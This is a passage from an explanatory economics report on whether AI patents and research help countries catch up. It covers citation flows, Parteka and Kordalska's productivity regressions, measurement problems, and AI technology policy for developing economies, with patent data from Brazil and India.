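Richer countries are cited more, which the study interprets as knowledge flowing from richer to poorer countries. But for a given number of AI patents, richer countries also cite others more, so poorer countries are not the main recipients of these flows. More than three quarters of the observations, each counting one country's citations to another in one year, were zero.

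A country with more patents has more documents in which a citation can appear, so some of the effect measured by b is automatic. The size of b therefore doesn't prove that a country must be good at AI before it can learn from others.

The study's citation counts for five leading economies can also be used to calculate localisation in AI. The figures below cover only citations among these five.

| | Share of its citations that go to its own AI patents | Share of the others' citations that go to its AI patents | Localisation (percentage points) |
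|---|---|---|---|
| China | 73% | 3% | 70 |
| United States | 80% | 24% | 56 |
| Japan | 51% | 6% | 45 |
| South Korea | 44% | 4% | 40 |
| European Union | 21% | 5% | 16 |

China has the highest localisation, which Lee treats as a mark of successful catch-up. But these figures combine patents from many offices, while Lee used only those from the American office, so home bias probably accounts for part of China's score. The second column is more informative, because nearly a quarter of the other economies' citations go to American patents and only 3% to Chinese ones.

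Chinese patents cite American AI patents about 138,000 times, and American patents cite Chinese ones about 26,000 times. Stanford HAI's AI Index reports the opposite imbalance, even though its team supplied the patent data for these counts, so either the Index or these counts may have the direction of citation reversed. These counts agree better with Fang and colleagues' finding that Chinese AI inventors rely more on American patents than American inventors rely on Chinese ones.

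### An opening or an accumulated advantage?

Lee suspected in 2019 that the new digital technologies were a counter-attack by rich countries against East Asia's catch-up. Perez and Soete's argument requires latecomers and leaders to start from the same position, but the leaders were ahead because most of these technologies came from the advanced economies. Lee still thought latecomers had time to respond, especially those with a manufacturing base.

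Patent data since then give some support to the idea that AI created an opening for latecomers. Guidetti and colleagues found that abrupt changes in the trend of AI and robotics patenting came mostly after 2010, which is consistent with such an opening. According to *Owning the Intelligence*, AI-patenting firms are on average just over 15 years old in China, South Korea and Israel, compared with 31 in the United States, 40 in Germany and 48 in Japan. The Chinese companies Baidu and Tencent overtook IBM and Google in AI patents granted in 2023. Japan's decline after a strong start also suggests that early leaders can lose their advantage.

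Other figures suggest that established companies have built up an advantage. Multinationals make up 23% of firms with AI patents but hold 56% of those patents. In a typical industry, the five largest holders have between a quarter and a third of the AI patents, which leaves room for newcomers, but in some industries the top five have over 80%. Patents also understate the concentration at the frontier, where a few companies with enough computing power build the most capable models.

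Whether AI is a technology in which latecomers can catch up probably depends on where they enter. Building frontier models favors countries with accumulated resources, while applying AI in an industry a country already knows looks more like the short-cycle entry that Lee describes. The precedents for that kind of entry are limited, though. South Korea had electronics firms and China had a huge manufacturing base, so neither is a precedent for a country with little industry of its own.

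## Does producing AI research make an economy more productive?

A country can catch up in AI without its AI research helping its economy catch up. To see whether the research helps, economists compare each country's AI papers and patents with its economy-wide productivity. Parteka and Kordalska (2023) did this for about 60 countries in *Artificial intelligence and productivity*. They found that countries with more AI research tend to have higher productivity. However, they found no link between AI patents and faster productivity growth, and they give little weight to the link they found for AI papers.

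In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The same seemed to be true of AI. OECD countries filed 34 times as many AI patent applications in 2016 as in 1985, while their patents of all kinds only about tripled. But growth in output per hour in rich economies fell from 2.1% a year in 2000–2007 to 1.1% a year in 2011–2019.

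### The growth equation

The patent data cover 35 OECD countries and 23 others from 1985 to 2016. An invention counts only if its owner filed it in at least two patent offices, and the credit goes to the applicant's country in fractions. The paper data come from Scopus and cover 35 OECD countries and 28 others from 1998 to 2017. Productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for price differences between countries. Parteka and Kordalska combined these in one equation:

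Δln(Y/L)ᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁ ln(Y/L)ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β₂ Δln(K/L)ᵢₜ + β₃ ln(AI/L)ᵢₜ + β₄ ln Zᵢₜ + μᵢ + υₜ + εᵢₜ

The letter i stands for a country, t for a year and ln for the natural logarithm, which turns equal percentage changes into equal steps.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δln(Y/L)ᵢₜ | Growth in output (Y) per unit of labour (L) this year |
| β₀ | A constant |
| β₁ ln(Y/L)ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ | Last year's productivity; a negative β₁ means that countries grow more slowly as they get richer |
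| β₂ Δln(K/L)ᵢₜ | Growth in machinery, buildings and other capital (K) per unit of labour |
| β₃ ln(AI/L)ᵢₜ | AI patents or papers per worker |
| β₄ ln Zᵢₜ | Other influences, such as patents of every kind, schooling, trade and the quality of regulation |
| μᵢ | Everything about a country that stays the same, such as its geography |
| υₜ | Everything that affects all countries in one year, such as a world recession |
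| εᵢₜ | Whatever is left over |

The coefficient of interest is β₃. If it is 0.003, doubling AI patents per worker is associated with productivity growth about 0.2 percentage points a year faster (0.003 × ln 2). Because μᵢ removes permanent differences between countries, the estimate depends on whether a country such as Japan grew unusually fast, relative to other countries, in the years when it had unusually many AI patents.

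### Turning yearly patents into a stock

A patent from 2012 may still be useful in 2016, so Parteka and Kordalska also calculated each country's patent stock, the sum of its past patents with older ones written down by 15% a year:

stock this year = patents this year + 0.85 × stock last year

Inventors were already filing patents before the data begin, so the formula divides the first year's count by the sum of the average growth rate and the 15% write-down. Suppose a country files 100, 150 and 200 AI patents in the first three years of data, and its assumed growth rate is 25%.

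| Year | New patents | Calculation | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 ÷ (0.25 + 0.15) | 250 |
| 2 | 150 | 150 + 0.85 × 250 | 362.5 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 + 0.85 × 362.5 | about 508 |

The starting value is partly guesswork. With an assumed growth rate of 10%, the first stock would be 400 and the third about 617. The error fades as the starting stock depreciates, and after ten years only a fifth of it remains. But many developing economies began patenting in AI only around 2000 or later, so the guess affects more of their data than of the data for the United States or Japan.

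The 15% rate is a convention from research on patents in general. If AI knowledge goes out of date faster than that, the stock gives too much weight to old patents.

### What Parteka and Kordalska found

Across all the countries, the correlation with the level of productivity is 0.43 for AI patents per worker and 0.60 for AI papers per worker. The correlations with productivity growth are slightly negative, at −0.10 and −0.12. These are weak evidence against a benefit from AI research, because rich countries do most of it and tend to grow more slowly. They have less technology left to borrow. The growth equation corrects for this by including last year's productivity.

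The table gives the main estimates of β₃, with significance levels in brackets. A result significant at 10% would turn up by chance less than one time in ten if there were no real relationship. Estimates with no brackets are not significant at 10%.

| AI measure, per worker | Countries | β₃ without overall patents or papers | β₃ with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents per year | OECD | 0.003 | 0.002 |
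| Patents per year | All | 0.003 (10%) | 0.000 |
| Patent stock, lag as instrument | OECD | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Patent stock, lag as instrument | All | 0.001 | −0.003 |
| Patent stock, R&D as instrument | OECD | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| Patent stock, R&D as instrument | All | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Papers per year | OECD | 0.007 (1%) | 0.003 |
| Papers per year | All | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Paper stock, lag as instrument | OECD | 0.026 (1%) | 0.013 |
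| Paper stock, lag as instrument | All | 0.019 (1%) | 0.016 (1%) |
| Paper stock, R&D as instrument | OECD | 0.024 (1%) | 0.020 (5%) |
| Paper stock, R&D as instrument | All | 0.022 (1%) | 0.017 (5%) |

Only one patent figure in the table, 0.003, is significant, and it falls to zero when the equation includes patents of every kind. Countries that file many AI patents also file many others, so the figure probably reflected general inventiveness. Crediting patents to the inventor's country gave two more significant results, 0.004 and 0.010, but both also faded when the equation included all patents. The patent result also held when the researchers added schooling, trade and regulation, and when they split the period in two.

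The instruments in the table deal with reverse causality. A fast-growing country can afford more AI research, so the two may rise together even if research does nothing for growth. An instrument is something that influences AI research but affects productivity growth only through that research. Parteka and Kordalska first used the previous year's stock, which is a weak safeguard because whatever made a country prosper last year often persists. They then added research spending in engineering and technology, which is further removed from AI patents but could raise productivity through ordinary engineering. Adding it also cut the patent sample from 51 countries to 22, because few countries report the figures.

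The estimates for papers are much less discouraging. Eleven of the twelve estimates that use paper stocks are significant, and all are positive, ranging from 0.013 to 0.026. Parteka and Kordalska suggest that papers record a wider range of AI innovation than patents do. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity.

But the estimated effect is suspiciously large. In the last row, β₃ is 0.017 and β₁ is −0.112, so doubling the stock of AI papers would at first raise growth by about 1.2 percentage points a year. This boost would fade as the country became richer, leaving productivity about 11% higher than it would otherwise have been (ln 2 × 0.017 ÷ 0.112 = 0.105). AI papers were only about 1% to 2% of all papers in these years, so for the estimate to be right, an AI paper would have to raise productivity dozens of times as much as an ordinary one. More probably, countries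 that were expanding their electronics industries and engineering schools also published more on AI, and the estimate reflected the effect of those changes.

### Why firms can gain when countries do not

Studies of individual companies tend to find that those with more AI inventions are more productive. Parteka and Kordalska cite one that followed 5,257 companies worldwide, each of which filed at least one AI patent between 2000 and 2016. Doubling a company's AI patent applications was associated with about 3% higher sales per worker, after controlling for its other patents. The association appeared only from 2009 onwards, and only in service companies and small or medium-sized firms.

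Marioni, Rincon-Aznar and Venturini (2024), in *Productivity performance, distance to frontier and AI innovation*, studied firms in 15 European countries from 2011 to 2019. They compared the change in a firm's productivity after it patented in AI with the change in similar firms that did not. The AI innovators gained between 6.2% and 17%. This comparison removes permanent differences between the two groups, but not differences that arise during the study period. For example, a talented new manager may lead a firm both to patent in AI and to become more productive.

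Even if these gains are real, they may be too small to see in national figures. Suppose firms with AI patents produce 2% of a country's output and become 10% more productive. National productivity would rise by 0.2%, perhaps spread over several years. In Parteka and Kordalska's OECD data, a typical year's growth differs from the average by about 4 percentage points, so a gain of that size would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. Since large firms were found to gain nothing measurable from AI patents, the national effect would be smaller still.

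Some of the firms' gains may also be other firms' losses. If a Polish insurer uses its AI invention to win customers from a Polish rival, its sales per worker rise and the rival's fall. A study of only inventing firms would record just the rise, even though national productivity may hardly change.

*Intelligent technologies and productivity spillovers* (Venturini, 2022) reports a more positive result for whole economies. It covers 32 industrialised countries from 1990 to 2014 and uses patents to measure the stock of knowledge in a set of technologies broader than AI, including flexible automation, 3D printing and big data. It estimates that a 1% larger stock of this knowledge raises aggregate productivity by between 0.01% and 0.06%. The stock tripled over the period, and on the paper's most conservative estimates it accounts for 3% to 8% of the change in productivity.

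The 3% to 8% is a share of the growth, not the amount by which productivity rose. With an effect of 0.01, tripling the stock raises productivity by only about 1.1% over the whole period (3^0.01 = 1.011). With an effect of 0.06, the increase is about 7%.

Parteka and Kordalska found no evidence of an effect, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out Venturini's result. For OECD countries, their β₃ with the lag as instrument is −0.001, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.004. The true value could plausibly lie between −0.009 and 0.007, two standard errors either side of the estimate. Dividing by 0.099, the size of β₁ in the same estimate, converts this into a long-run effect on productivity between about −0.09 and 0.07. Venturini's whole range lies within those limits.

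Venturini's wider set of technologies also makes an effect easier to detect but harder to attribute to AI, because factory automation might explain most of it.

### Why AI patents might show no effect

Perhaps there was too little AI for its effect to be measurable. OECD countries filed almost 3,700 AI patent applications in 2016 and the other countries about 800, which was roughly 2% of their patents. In one of the estimates for all countries, the coefficient on patents of every kind is 0.017. If AI patents made up 2% of the total and were worth the same as other patents, their coefficient would be roughly 0.0003, a tenth of the standard error of 0.003. AI patents would have had to be worth around 20 times as much as ordinary ones for their effect to be detectable.

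This is the most convincing explanation of the null result, and it means that Parteka and Kordalska's study provides little evidence about the present. Most of the 34-fold rise in AI patent grants between 2010 and 2024 came after the period they studied.

The gains from AI may also be delayed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called one form of this delay the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and then climbs. Suppose a bank with 100 employees processes 1,000 loans a month. It assigns ten employees to clean up its records and learn a new AI system, and the other 90 process 900 loans. Measured productivity falls by 10%, which understates the bank's progress because the ten are building something valuable that national accounts often miss. Once the system works, the same 100 people process 1,200 loans. Measured productivity then rises by a third,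 which overstates the real improvement of 20% over the old method.

If AI follows this pattern, an equation with a single coefficient for all years averages the dip with the climb and may show no effect. Parteka and Kordalska linked each year's growth to the same year's AI research. They argued that the figures already reflect earlier work because publication and patenting are slow. This argument is weak for their patents, which they dated by the first application, close to the time of invention. The patent stock allows for some delay, since a five-year-old patent still counts for 44% of its original weight, but it gives the most weight to the newest patents, which have had the least time to raise productivity.

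The evidence on J-curves in digital technology is mixed. Parteka and Kordalska cite studies of the United States and Japan that support the idea, and a study of 11 European countries and the United States that found against it. Venturini's results may also fit a J-curve. Computers are a partial precedent, since information technology helped American productivity growth recover after 1995. Europe gained less from the same technology, so later gains are not guaranteed. The J-curve is also hard to refute, because its supporters can explain any disappointing year as part of the dip. It can be tested only if someone says in advance how long the dip should last.

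Another explanation is that the gains go to the users of AI, who may live in a different country from its inventors. Aldasoro, Pal and colleagues, in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, studied more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Because good firms adopt AI sooner, they isolated its effect by predicting each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. They found that using AI raised labour productivity by 4%, mainly by increasing capital per worker, with no loss of jobs.

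A 4% productivity gain among firms that use AI can raise national productivity more than a 10% gain among firms that invent it, because far more firms can use AI than invent it. If the firms using AI produced a quarter of national output, national productivity would rise by 1%, compared with 0.2% in the earlier example of inventing firms.

Parteka and Kordalska's equation cannot detect gains that spread in this way, because it measures only what the inventing country gains beyond other countries. If an American invention raises productivity equally in every country, the year effect υₜ absorbs the whole gain and β₃ stays at zero. Older evidence suggests that shared gains can be large. *Economic growth, tfp convergence and world exports of ideas* covers 16 OECD countries over 120 years and finds that the international stock of patents, together with knowledge that arrived through imports, raised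 productivity and helped the countries converge.

### How errors in classifying patents shrink the result

The remaining explanation is that the AI patent counts are wrong. Random errors in a count push its estimated coefficient towards zero, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

estimated coefficient = true coefficient × S / (S + N)

S is the variance, or spread, of the true counts, and N is the variance of the random errors. If the errors are small compared with the differences between the true counts, the fraction is close to 1 and has little effect.

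A growth equation removes most of the real differences in AI patenting. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.010, the logarithm of AI patents per worker has a variance of 4, and the random errors have a variance of 0.4. Suppose also that permanent differences between countries and worldwide trends account for 90% of the true variance, and that overall patenting accounts for 60% of the rest.

| What the equation compares | True variance left (S) | S / (S + N) | Estimated coefficient |
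|---|---|---|---|
| All countries and years directly | 4 | 0.91 | 0.009 |
| After country and year effects | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| After overall patenting as well | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.003 |

The errors are the same size in every row, but in the last row they reduce the estimated effect by more than two thirds. This attenuation could explain why the coefficient on AI patents shrinks when the equation includes overall patenting, even if AI patents do raise productivity.

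Many classification errors do not affect the estimate of β₃, however. Suppose the OECD search that Parteka and Kordalska used found only 40% of the AI patents in every country and every year. All the counts would shrink by the same factor, which becomes a constant after taking logarithms and leaves β₃ unchanged. A method can also miss more patents in Brazil than in Britain without affecting β₃, as long as the proportion missed in each country stays the same over time. Only errors that change within a country over time, and change differently from those in other countries, cause attenuation.

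Other errors push the coefficient up. When a search wrongly labels many ordinary patents as AI, the AI count partly measures ordinary patenting. Overall patenting goes with faster growth in most of the estimates, so a contaminated AI count would seem to raise growth until the equation included patents of every kind, which is what happened with the 0.003 coefficient.

Instruments offer a partial check on attenuation, since an instrument whose errors are unrelated to those in the patent count removes the bias. Last year's patent stock is not such an instrument, because 85% of its errors carry over into this year's stock. Errors in research spending should be unrelated to those in the patent count, and the estimates that use research spending as an instrument are still close to zero. But Parteka and Kordalska combined research spending with the lagged stock and lost more than half their countries,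 so attenuation may still be part of the explanation. The small number of AI patents is enough to explain the result without attenuation.

### Evidence since 2024

*Labor in the Age of AI* (Kjosevski, Petkovski and Stojkov, forthcoming 2027) examines the 27 EU countries from 2019 to 2024. It finds that AI readiness, meaning how well prepared a country is to use AI, is associated with modestly higher labour productivity. It also finds positive effects from research spending and foreign investment.

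These data are much more recent than Parteka and Kordalska's, but they measure readiness to use AI, and a country can be ready without publishing or patenting much of its own. The period is also short and includes the pandemic, when output fell sharply and then rebounded by different amounts in different countries. A modest effect of AI may be hard to separate from this uneven recovery.

Other studies look at how AI specialisation relates to a country's economy. Chun, Hur and Hwang (2024), in *AI technology specialization and national competitiveness*, found that countries tend to specialise in AI technologies close to their existing strengths, and that scientific knowledge also helps them specialise. Despite its title, the paper explains how countries come to specialise, not whether they prosper afterwards. *AI specialization for pathways of economic diversification* links private investment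 in AI to the goods and services that more than 80 countries export, which could help a government see which industries lie near its AI strengths. But a country that is good at computing may both export software and attract AI investment, so a link between the two does not show that AI caused the exports.

AI knowledge may also raise productivity indirectly, by making other kinds of invention easier. D'Alessandro, Santarelli and Vivarelli (2026) tested this in *The Interplay Between AI and Technological Relatedness in Shaping Regional Innovation*, using patents from 302 European regions between 1986 and 2021. Regions with more AI knowledge patented more across 670 classes of technology. They also depended less on their existing strengths, so AI seems to help inventors move into unfamiliar fields.

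If the same held for poorer countries, it would loosen the constraint of relatedness. But the study covers only Europe, and more patents do not necessarily mean more output. The result is also a correlation, and a strong university may give a region both more AI knowledge and more inventions in other fields.

### What a test of catch-up would look like

In Parteka and Kordalska's equation, AI research has the same effect in every country, so even a perfect estimate of β₃ would not show whether it helps lagging countries catch up. For that to happen, the effect would have to be larger in countries further behind, because equal gains would leave the gap unchanged.

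Griffith, Redding and van Reenen (2004), in *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, tested for such a difference in research generally, using industries in twelve OECD countries. They found that research spending matters both for innovation and for catching up with the technological leader. Adapted to AI research and whole countries, the test looks like this:

growth of A = δ × gap + ρ × R + θ × (R × gap) + controls + country effect + year effect + error

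A is the country's productivity, F is the frontier's productivity, and R is the logarithm of the country's AI research stock per worker. The gap is ln(F/A), and both the gap and R are from the previous year. The coefficient δ measures how fast a country closes the gap without any AI research effect, and ρ measures the effect of AI research in a country already at the frontier. The interaction coefficient, θ, measures how much that effect increases as the gap widens.

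Suppose ρ is 0 and θ is 0.01. At the frontier, doubling AI research has no effect on growth. In a country with half the frontier's productivity, the gap is ln 2, or 0.69, and doubling AI research adds about 0.5 percentage points to annual growth. In a country with a quarter of the frontier's productivity, it adds nearly 1 point. An equation without the interaction would estimate one average effect for all these countries, which could be too small to detect if most of the sample were rich.

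Adding the term R × gap to Parteka and Kordalska's equation would turn it into this test. Their year effects already account for the frontier, which is the same for every country in a given year, and their β₁ on last year's productivity corresponds to δ with the sign reversed.

Comparing the two samples is a crude way to test whether AI research helps countries that are behind more than it helps the leaders. If it did, β₃ should rise when the 23 to 28 non-OECD countries join the sample. For patents it hardly changes, and for the paper stock it is, if anything, slightly lower. But OECD membership is a poor guide to which countries are behind, since Mexico and Turkey are members and Singapore and Hong Kong are not. South Africa is the only sub-Saharan African country in either sample.

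Marioni and colleagues used an interaction test to see whether AI innovation raises productivity more in firms further from the frontier. AI innovation raised productivity by 2.1% to 6%, with some evidence of an extra 0.3% to 0.7% for those firms. The extra gain is consistent with catch-up, but it is small compared with the gain shared by all innovating firms. In NIESR's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Narrow the Productivity Gap*, an interview about the findings, the researchers argue that AI could create opportunities across the whole economy. However, the gap would narrow only if enough lagging firms innovated in AI, and firms closer to the frontier are generally more likely to do so.

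Another study, of EU firms that patented between 2010 and 2017, had less clear results. On average, patents on applications of AI were associated with lower sales per worker. The effect was more favourable for firms further behind the frontier, but only at the 10% significance level. Among firms far from the frontier, small ones seemed to gain from patents on applications and large ones to lose, while patents on AI methods showed the opposite pattern. Because the results change sign with the size of the firm and the type of patent, it is hard to draw a general lesson about latecomers from them.

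The firm results also cannot replace a test on countries. A lagging firm in Germany can draw on German schools, courts and suppliers, and can hire engineers from a leading firm nearby. A firm in Ghana at the same distance from the frontier has fewer of these advantages. In Abramovitz's terms, the German firm has the social capability to exploit what it learns. A country-level test would therefore need to include poorer countries, where both the gap to the frontier and the obstacles to closing it are larger.

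A country with no AI patents in a given year drops out of an equation that uses ln(AI/L), because zero has no logarithm. Parteka and Kordalska's data contain 1,829 country-years with a figure for overall patenting but only 861 with a figure for AI patents. Five-year averages and stocks recover some of the missing country-years, but a country that has never patented in AI is still excluded. Papers are a better measure for this purpose, since almost every country publishes some. Economists could also use a method that accepts zeros, as trade economists do when they study pairs of countries that do not trade.

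The test should also include a separate measure of AI use. Countries that publish more on AI probably also adopt it sooner, so without that measure, economists could mistake an effect of buying foreign systems for an effect of research. With both measures, they could see whether a country with AI researchers gets more out of the systems it buys, as Cohen and Levinthal's argument predicts.

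## What do the trends imply for technology policy in developing economies?

Governments have to decide what to spend on AI before economists have run such a test. The advice they receive differs mainly on whether a poorer country should fund its own AI research or concentrate on using what others have built.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends that low- and middle-income countries adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local languages, laws and conditions, and only later advance the technology by building frontier models. According to the report, cost makes frontier models unrealistic for most of these countries in the near future. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle plan to spend about $775 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's economic output in 2025. Using a model is cheap by comparison. The price of processing a million tokens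 (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) with a model as good as the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 two years later.

Foreign tools often work badly when adopted unchanged. A medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria. Another, which screens photographs of the eye for a complication of diabetes, rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training data. The World Bank therefore expects the largest gains to come from adapting tools to local conditions.

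A 2026 World Bank survey gives some support for starting with use. Among firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand that did not use AI, the most common reasons were lack of knowledge and cost. The World Bank also projects that AI will raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones, and attributes about two thirds of that gap to wider adoption. Neither finding tests the order of the three steps, and the second is a projection, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect.

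UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations trade and development body, emphasises that a few countries and companies dominate AI research and the AI market. It names infrastructure, data and skills as the three areas where policy can have the most effect, and assesses countries' readiness to adopt and develop AI. It also stresses cooperation between countries through shared infrastructure, open innovation and training partnerships. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) similarly lists "four Cs", which are connectivity, compute, context (data) and competency (skills), and calls investment in them largely "no-regret".

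These foundations help both research and use, so a government can start on them without deciding whether research or use should come first. The lists are less helpful when money is short. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and nine in ten of the region's 10-year-olds cannot read a simple text. A government facing these conditions would probably gain more from power lines and primary schools than from a computing cluster for researchers.

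### The case for research at home

Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity is one reason to fund research early. If a health ministry has to choose between ten foreign systems for detecting tuberculosis, someone has to test them on local patients, understand why they fail and retrain the best one. Adapting AI therefore takes people with research training, and the World Bank itself recommends teaching computer science and data science. The disagreement is largely about timing. Researchers take years to train, so a country that waits until AI is in wide use may have nobody able to adapt it.

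Many AI researchers trained in developing economies may leave. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) argues that migration to foreign technology hubs weakens poorer countries' ability to develop AI. According to World Bank figures, India had an average net loss of about 200 top AI authors and inventors a month between 2011 and 2024, while the United States gained almost as many. Money for doctoral training may therefore benefit richer countries unless graduates have laboratories and jobs to stay for. Emigrants can still help by working with colleagues at home.

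Language is another reason, because large companies have little commercial incentive to serve languages whose speakers are few or poor. Lelapa AI built InkubaLM, a model trained directly in five African languages, and some regional models can outperform the largest global ones in local languages. But this is mainly an argument for adapting existing models, since a team can often start from an open model, which anyone may download and modify.

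Some governments also want independence from foreign suppliers, or "AI sovereignty". Stanford HAI describes the worry that export controls or a diplomatic dispute could cut off access to computing. By 2025, China had 85 state-backed AI supercomputers, Europe and Central Asia had 44, and North America had 41, but Latin America had only eight, the Middle East and North Africa three, and South Asia two.

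The World Bank objects that a local data centre still depends on foreign chips, and that countries building separate systems lose economies of scale. It suggests running open models on computers that several countries share. This depends on companies continuing to release good open models. Open models' share of notable new models fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025, and Meta, once a leading supplier, has moved towards closed models. Released models remain available but become outdated. A country that cannot build a frontier model therefore benefits from a modest research base, because its engineers could keep improving an older open model if newer ones stopped appearing.

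### Who uses AI

World Bank figures for ChatGPT show how unequal the use of AI was in April 2025.

| Income group | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| High-income countries | Nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle-income countries | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 4.7% |
| Low-income countries | 0.7% |

Upper-middle-income and lower-middle-income countries have similar levels of ChatGPT use, although the upper-middle-income group had almost five times the research impact in the 2010s. Research counts therefore exaggerate the difference in use. China explains part of the contrast, because it accounts for much of the upper-middle-income group's research but OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there. The usage figures leave out people without internet access, so the gap between rich and poor countries is wider across whole populations.

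The gap looks much smaller among companies. In the 2026 survey, about a fifth of firms with 5 to 19 workers in the six developing countries had adopted AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. But the survey covered only formal firms with at least five workers, and none of the six is a low-income country. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves.

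Using AI does not guarantee a gain, either. An AI assistant on WhatsApp gave Kenyan business owners advice on stock, customers and marketing, but it helped only businesses that were already doing well, whose owners were better at choosing which advice to follow. These owners' absorptive capacity came from management skill rather than AI research.

### Reading a country's data

The same pattern in papers and patents can have different causes, and each cause calls for a different policy. An analyst usually needs another kind of data to tell the causes apart.

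| Pattern | Possible explanation | Data that would point to it | Policy it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many papers, few patents | Companies do not use university research | Few papers written with local companies | Pay for joint projects that companies help choose |
| Many papers, few patents | Local engineers invent for foreign owners | Many local inventors on foreign-owned patents | Help engineers start companies or move to local ones |
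| Many papers, few patents | Researchers produce software that local law excludes from patents | Widely used public code; software exports | Leave patenting alone and support software firms |
| Many domestic patents, few abroad | Subsidies or weak examination inflate the count | Owners stop renewing when they must pay the fees themselves | End the payments and examine more strictly |
| Many domestic patents, few abroad | The inventions suit local conditions | Strong local sales; renewals at the owner's expense | Help more local firms use the inventions |
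| Many domestic patents, few abroad | Owners cannot afford foreign lawyers and fees | Export sales of products without foreign patents | Lend exporters the cost of filing |
| Most papers have foreign co-authors | Local researchers are learning from their partners | Local authors lead more papers each year and later publish without the partners | Keep paying for exchanges |
| Most papers have foreign co-authors | Foreign teams use local staff mainly to collect data | Local authors seldom lead a paper or choose its topic | Fund projects led from home |
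| Most papers have foreign co-authors | Emigrants still list a home university | The authors' main jobs are abroad | Pay emigrants to teach and supervise at home |
| Few papers or patents, rising use of AI | The country is adopting foreign tools successfully | Productivity rises in firms after they adopt | Spend on training and connectivity first |
| Few papers or patents, rising use of AI | Databases miss local research | Many papers in local journals and languages | Improve the records before changing research policy |

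According to WIPO's *Patents and utility models*, Iranian applicants made 98.6% of their 2024 patent applications at home, compared with 72% for Brazilians. International sanctions probably make it hard for Iranians to file abroad, so Iran's high share of domestic filings is not good evidence that its inventions are weak.

South Africa's patent office received roughly 8,900 applications across all technologies and Iran's roughly 8,700, but WIPO's *Patents highlights* reports that foreigners filed most of South Africa's. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) explains that South Africa's office checks only whether the paperwork is in order. The office granted a patent naming an AI system called DABUS as the inventor, while Canada's patent authorities refused one. A rise in South African grants would therefore show that more applications had their paperwork in order, but it would be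 weak evidence of more invention.

### Who files AI patents in Brazil and India

Nexus, a Brazilian research company, counted 264 AI patent applications at Brazil's patent office from 2019 to 2024 in *Inteligência artificial* (2025). Brazilians filed 59.8% of them and foreigners 39.8%. Americans made up about 60% of the foreign group and Chinese applicants 24%. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei filed the most applications, with 18, followed by the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, with eight. Companies filing alone made 62% of the applications, individuals 23% and educational institutions 9%. Health was the largest field, with a quarter of the total, and agriculture had 8%.

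Brazilians appear to be unusually active in AI, since residents filed only 30% of all patent applications in Brazil in 2024 (8,304 of 27,701), according to the law firm BMA. But the 264 AI applications that Nexus found over six years are fewer than two in every thousand that the patent office receives, so Nexus probably found only those that mention AI prominently. If foreign companies more often describe their inventions in narrower technical terms, their real share of AI applications is higher than the 40% Nexus found.

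The yearly figures also exaggerate the recent fall in applications. Nexus counted 78 for 2022, 13 for 2023 and four for 2024, but much of that fall reflects the 18-month secrecy period and the extra time that WIPO's scheme gives foreign companies. Only eight of the 264 applications had become granted patents.

India's numbers are far larger. Nasscom, the technology industry association, counts 86,000 AI patent applications in India from 2010 to 2025, more than a quarter of all technology filings. Few have been granted. TelecomLive's *India’s AI patent grant ratio much lower at 0.37%* quotes Nasscom's grant rates of 0.37% for all applicants, 1% for educational institutions and 40% for companies. These rates cannot all be right unless companies filed less than 1% of the applications, so they support only the broad conclusion that companies have a higher grant rate than universities. Even that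 gap partly reflects timing, because many university applications are recent and still awaiting a decision.

### Using inventions patented elsewhere

No patent covers the whole world, which helps countries that are catching up. If a Chinese company has a patent only in China on a way to grade coffee beans by camera, a Kenyan firm can build a machine that uses the method and sell it in Kenya without a licence. It would need a licence to sell the machine in China.

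Most AI inventions are probably free to use in most developing economies because they are not patented there. IPWatchdog's *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (2026) reports that international patent families are a small share of generative AI filings, so most of the inventions are protected only in their home markets. The growth in Chinese and American patents is therefore less of a legal barrier to poorer countries than the totals suggest, and a government that weakened its own patent law would free few additional AI inventions.

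A firm still has to check its own country's patent register, since the owner may have filed there, and an owner who hasn't may still have time to do so. Even where no patent exists, copyright in the code and a model's licence terms can restrict use. Small companies seldom have staff who can search for these rights, so a ministry could pay the patent office to do it for them and to translate useful foreign patents. In Brazil, such a service would have to check telecoms especially carefully because of Huawei's patent applications.

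The right to copy an invention does not provide everything needed to make it work. The coffee patent may describe the camera and the neural network without including the thousands of labelled photographs used to train the network. It also does not teach the practical knowledge of engineers who know why a model fails on wet beans. The Kenyan firm has to photograph local varieties, pay experts to grade them and rent computing power. Foreign patents are therefore most useful to countries with engineers who can fill those gaps, so absorptive capacity still matters.

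### When counts become targets

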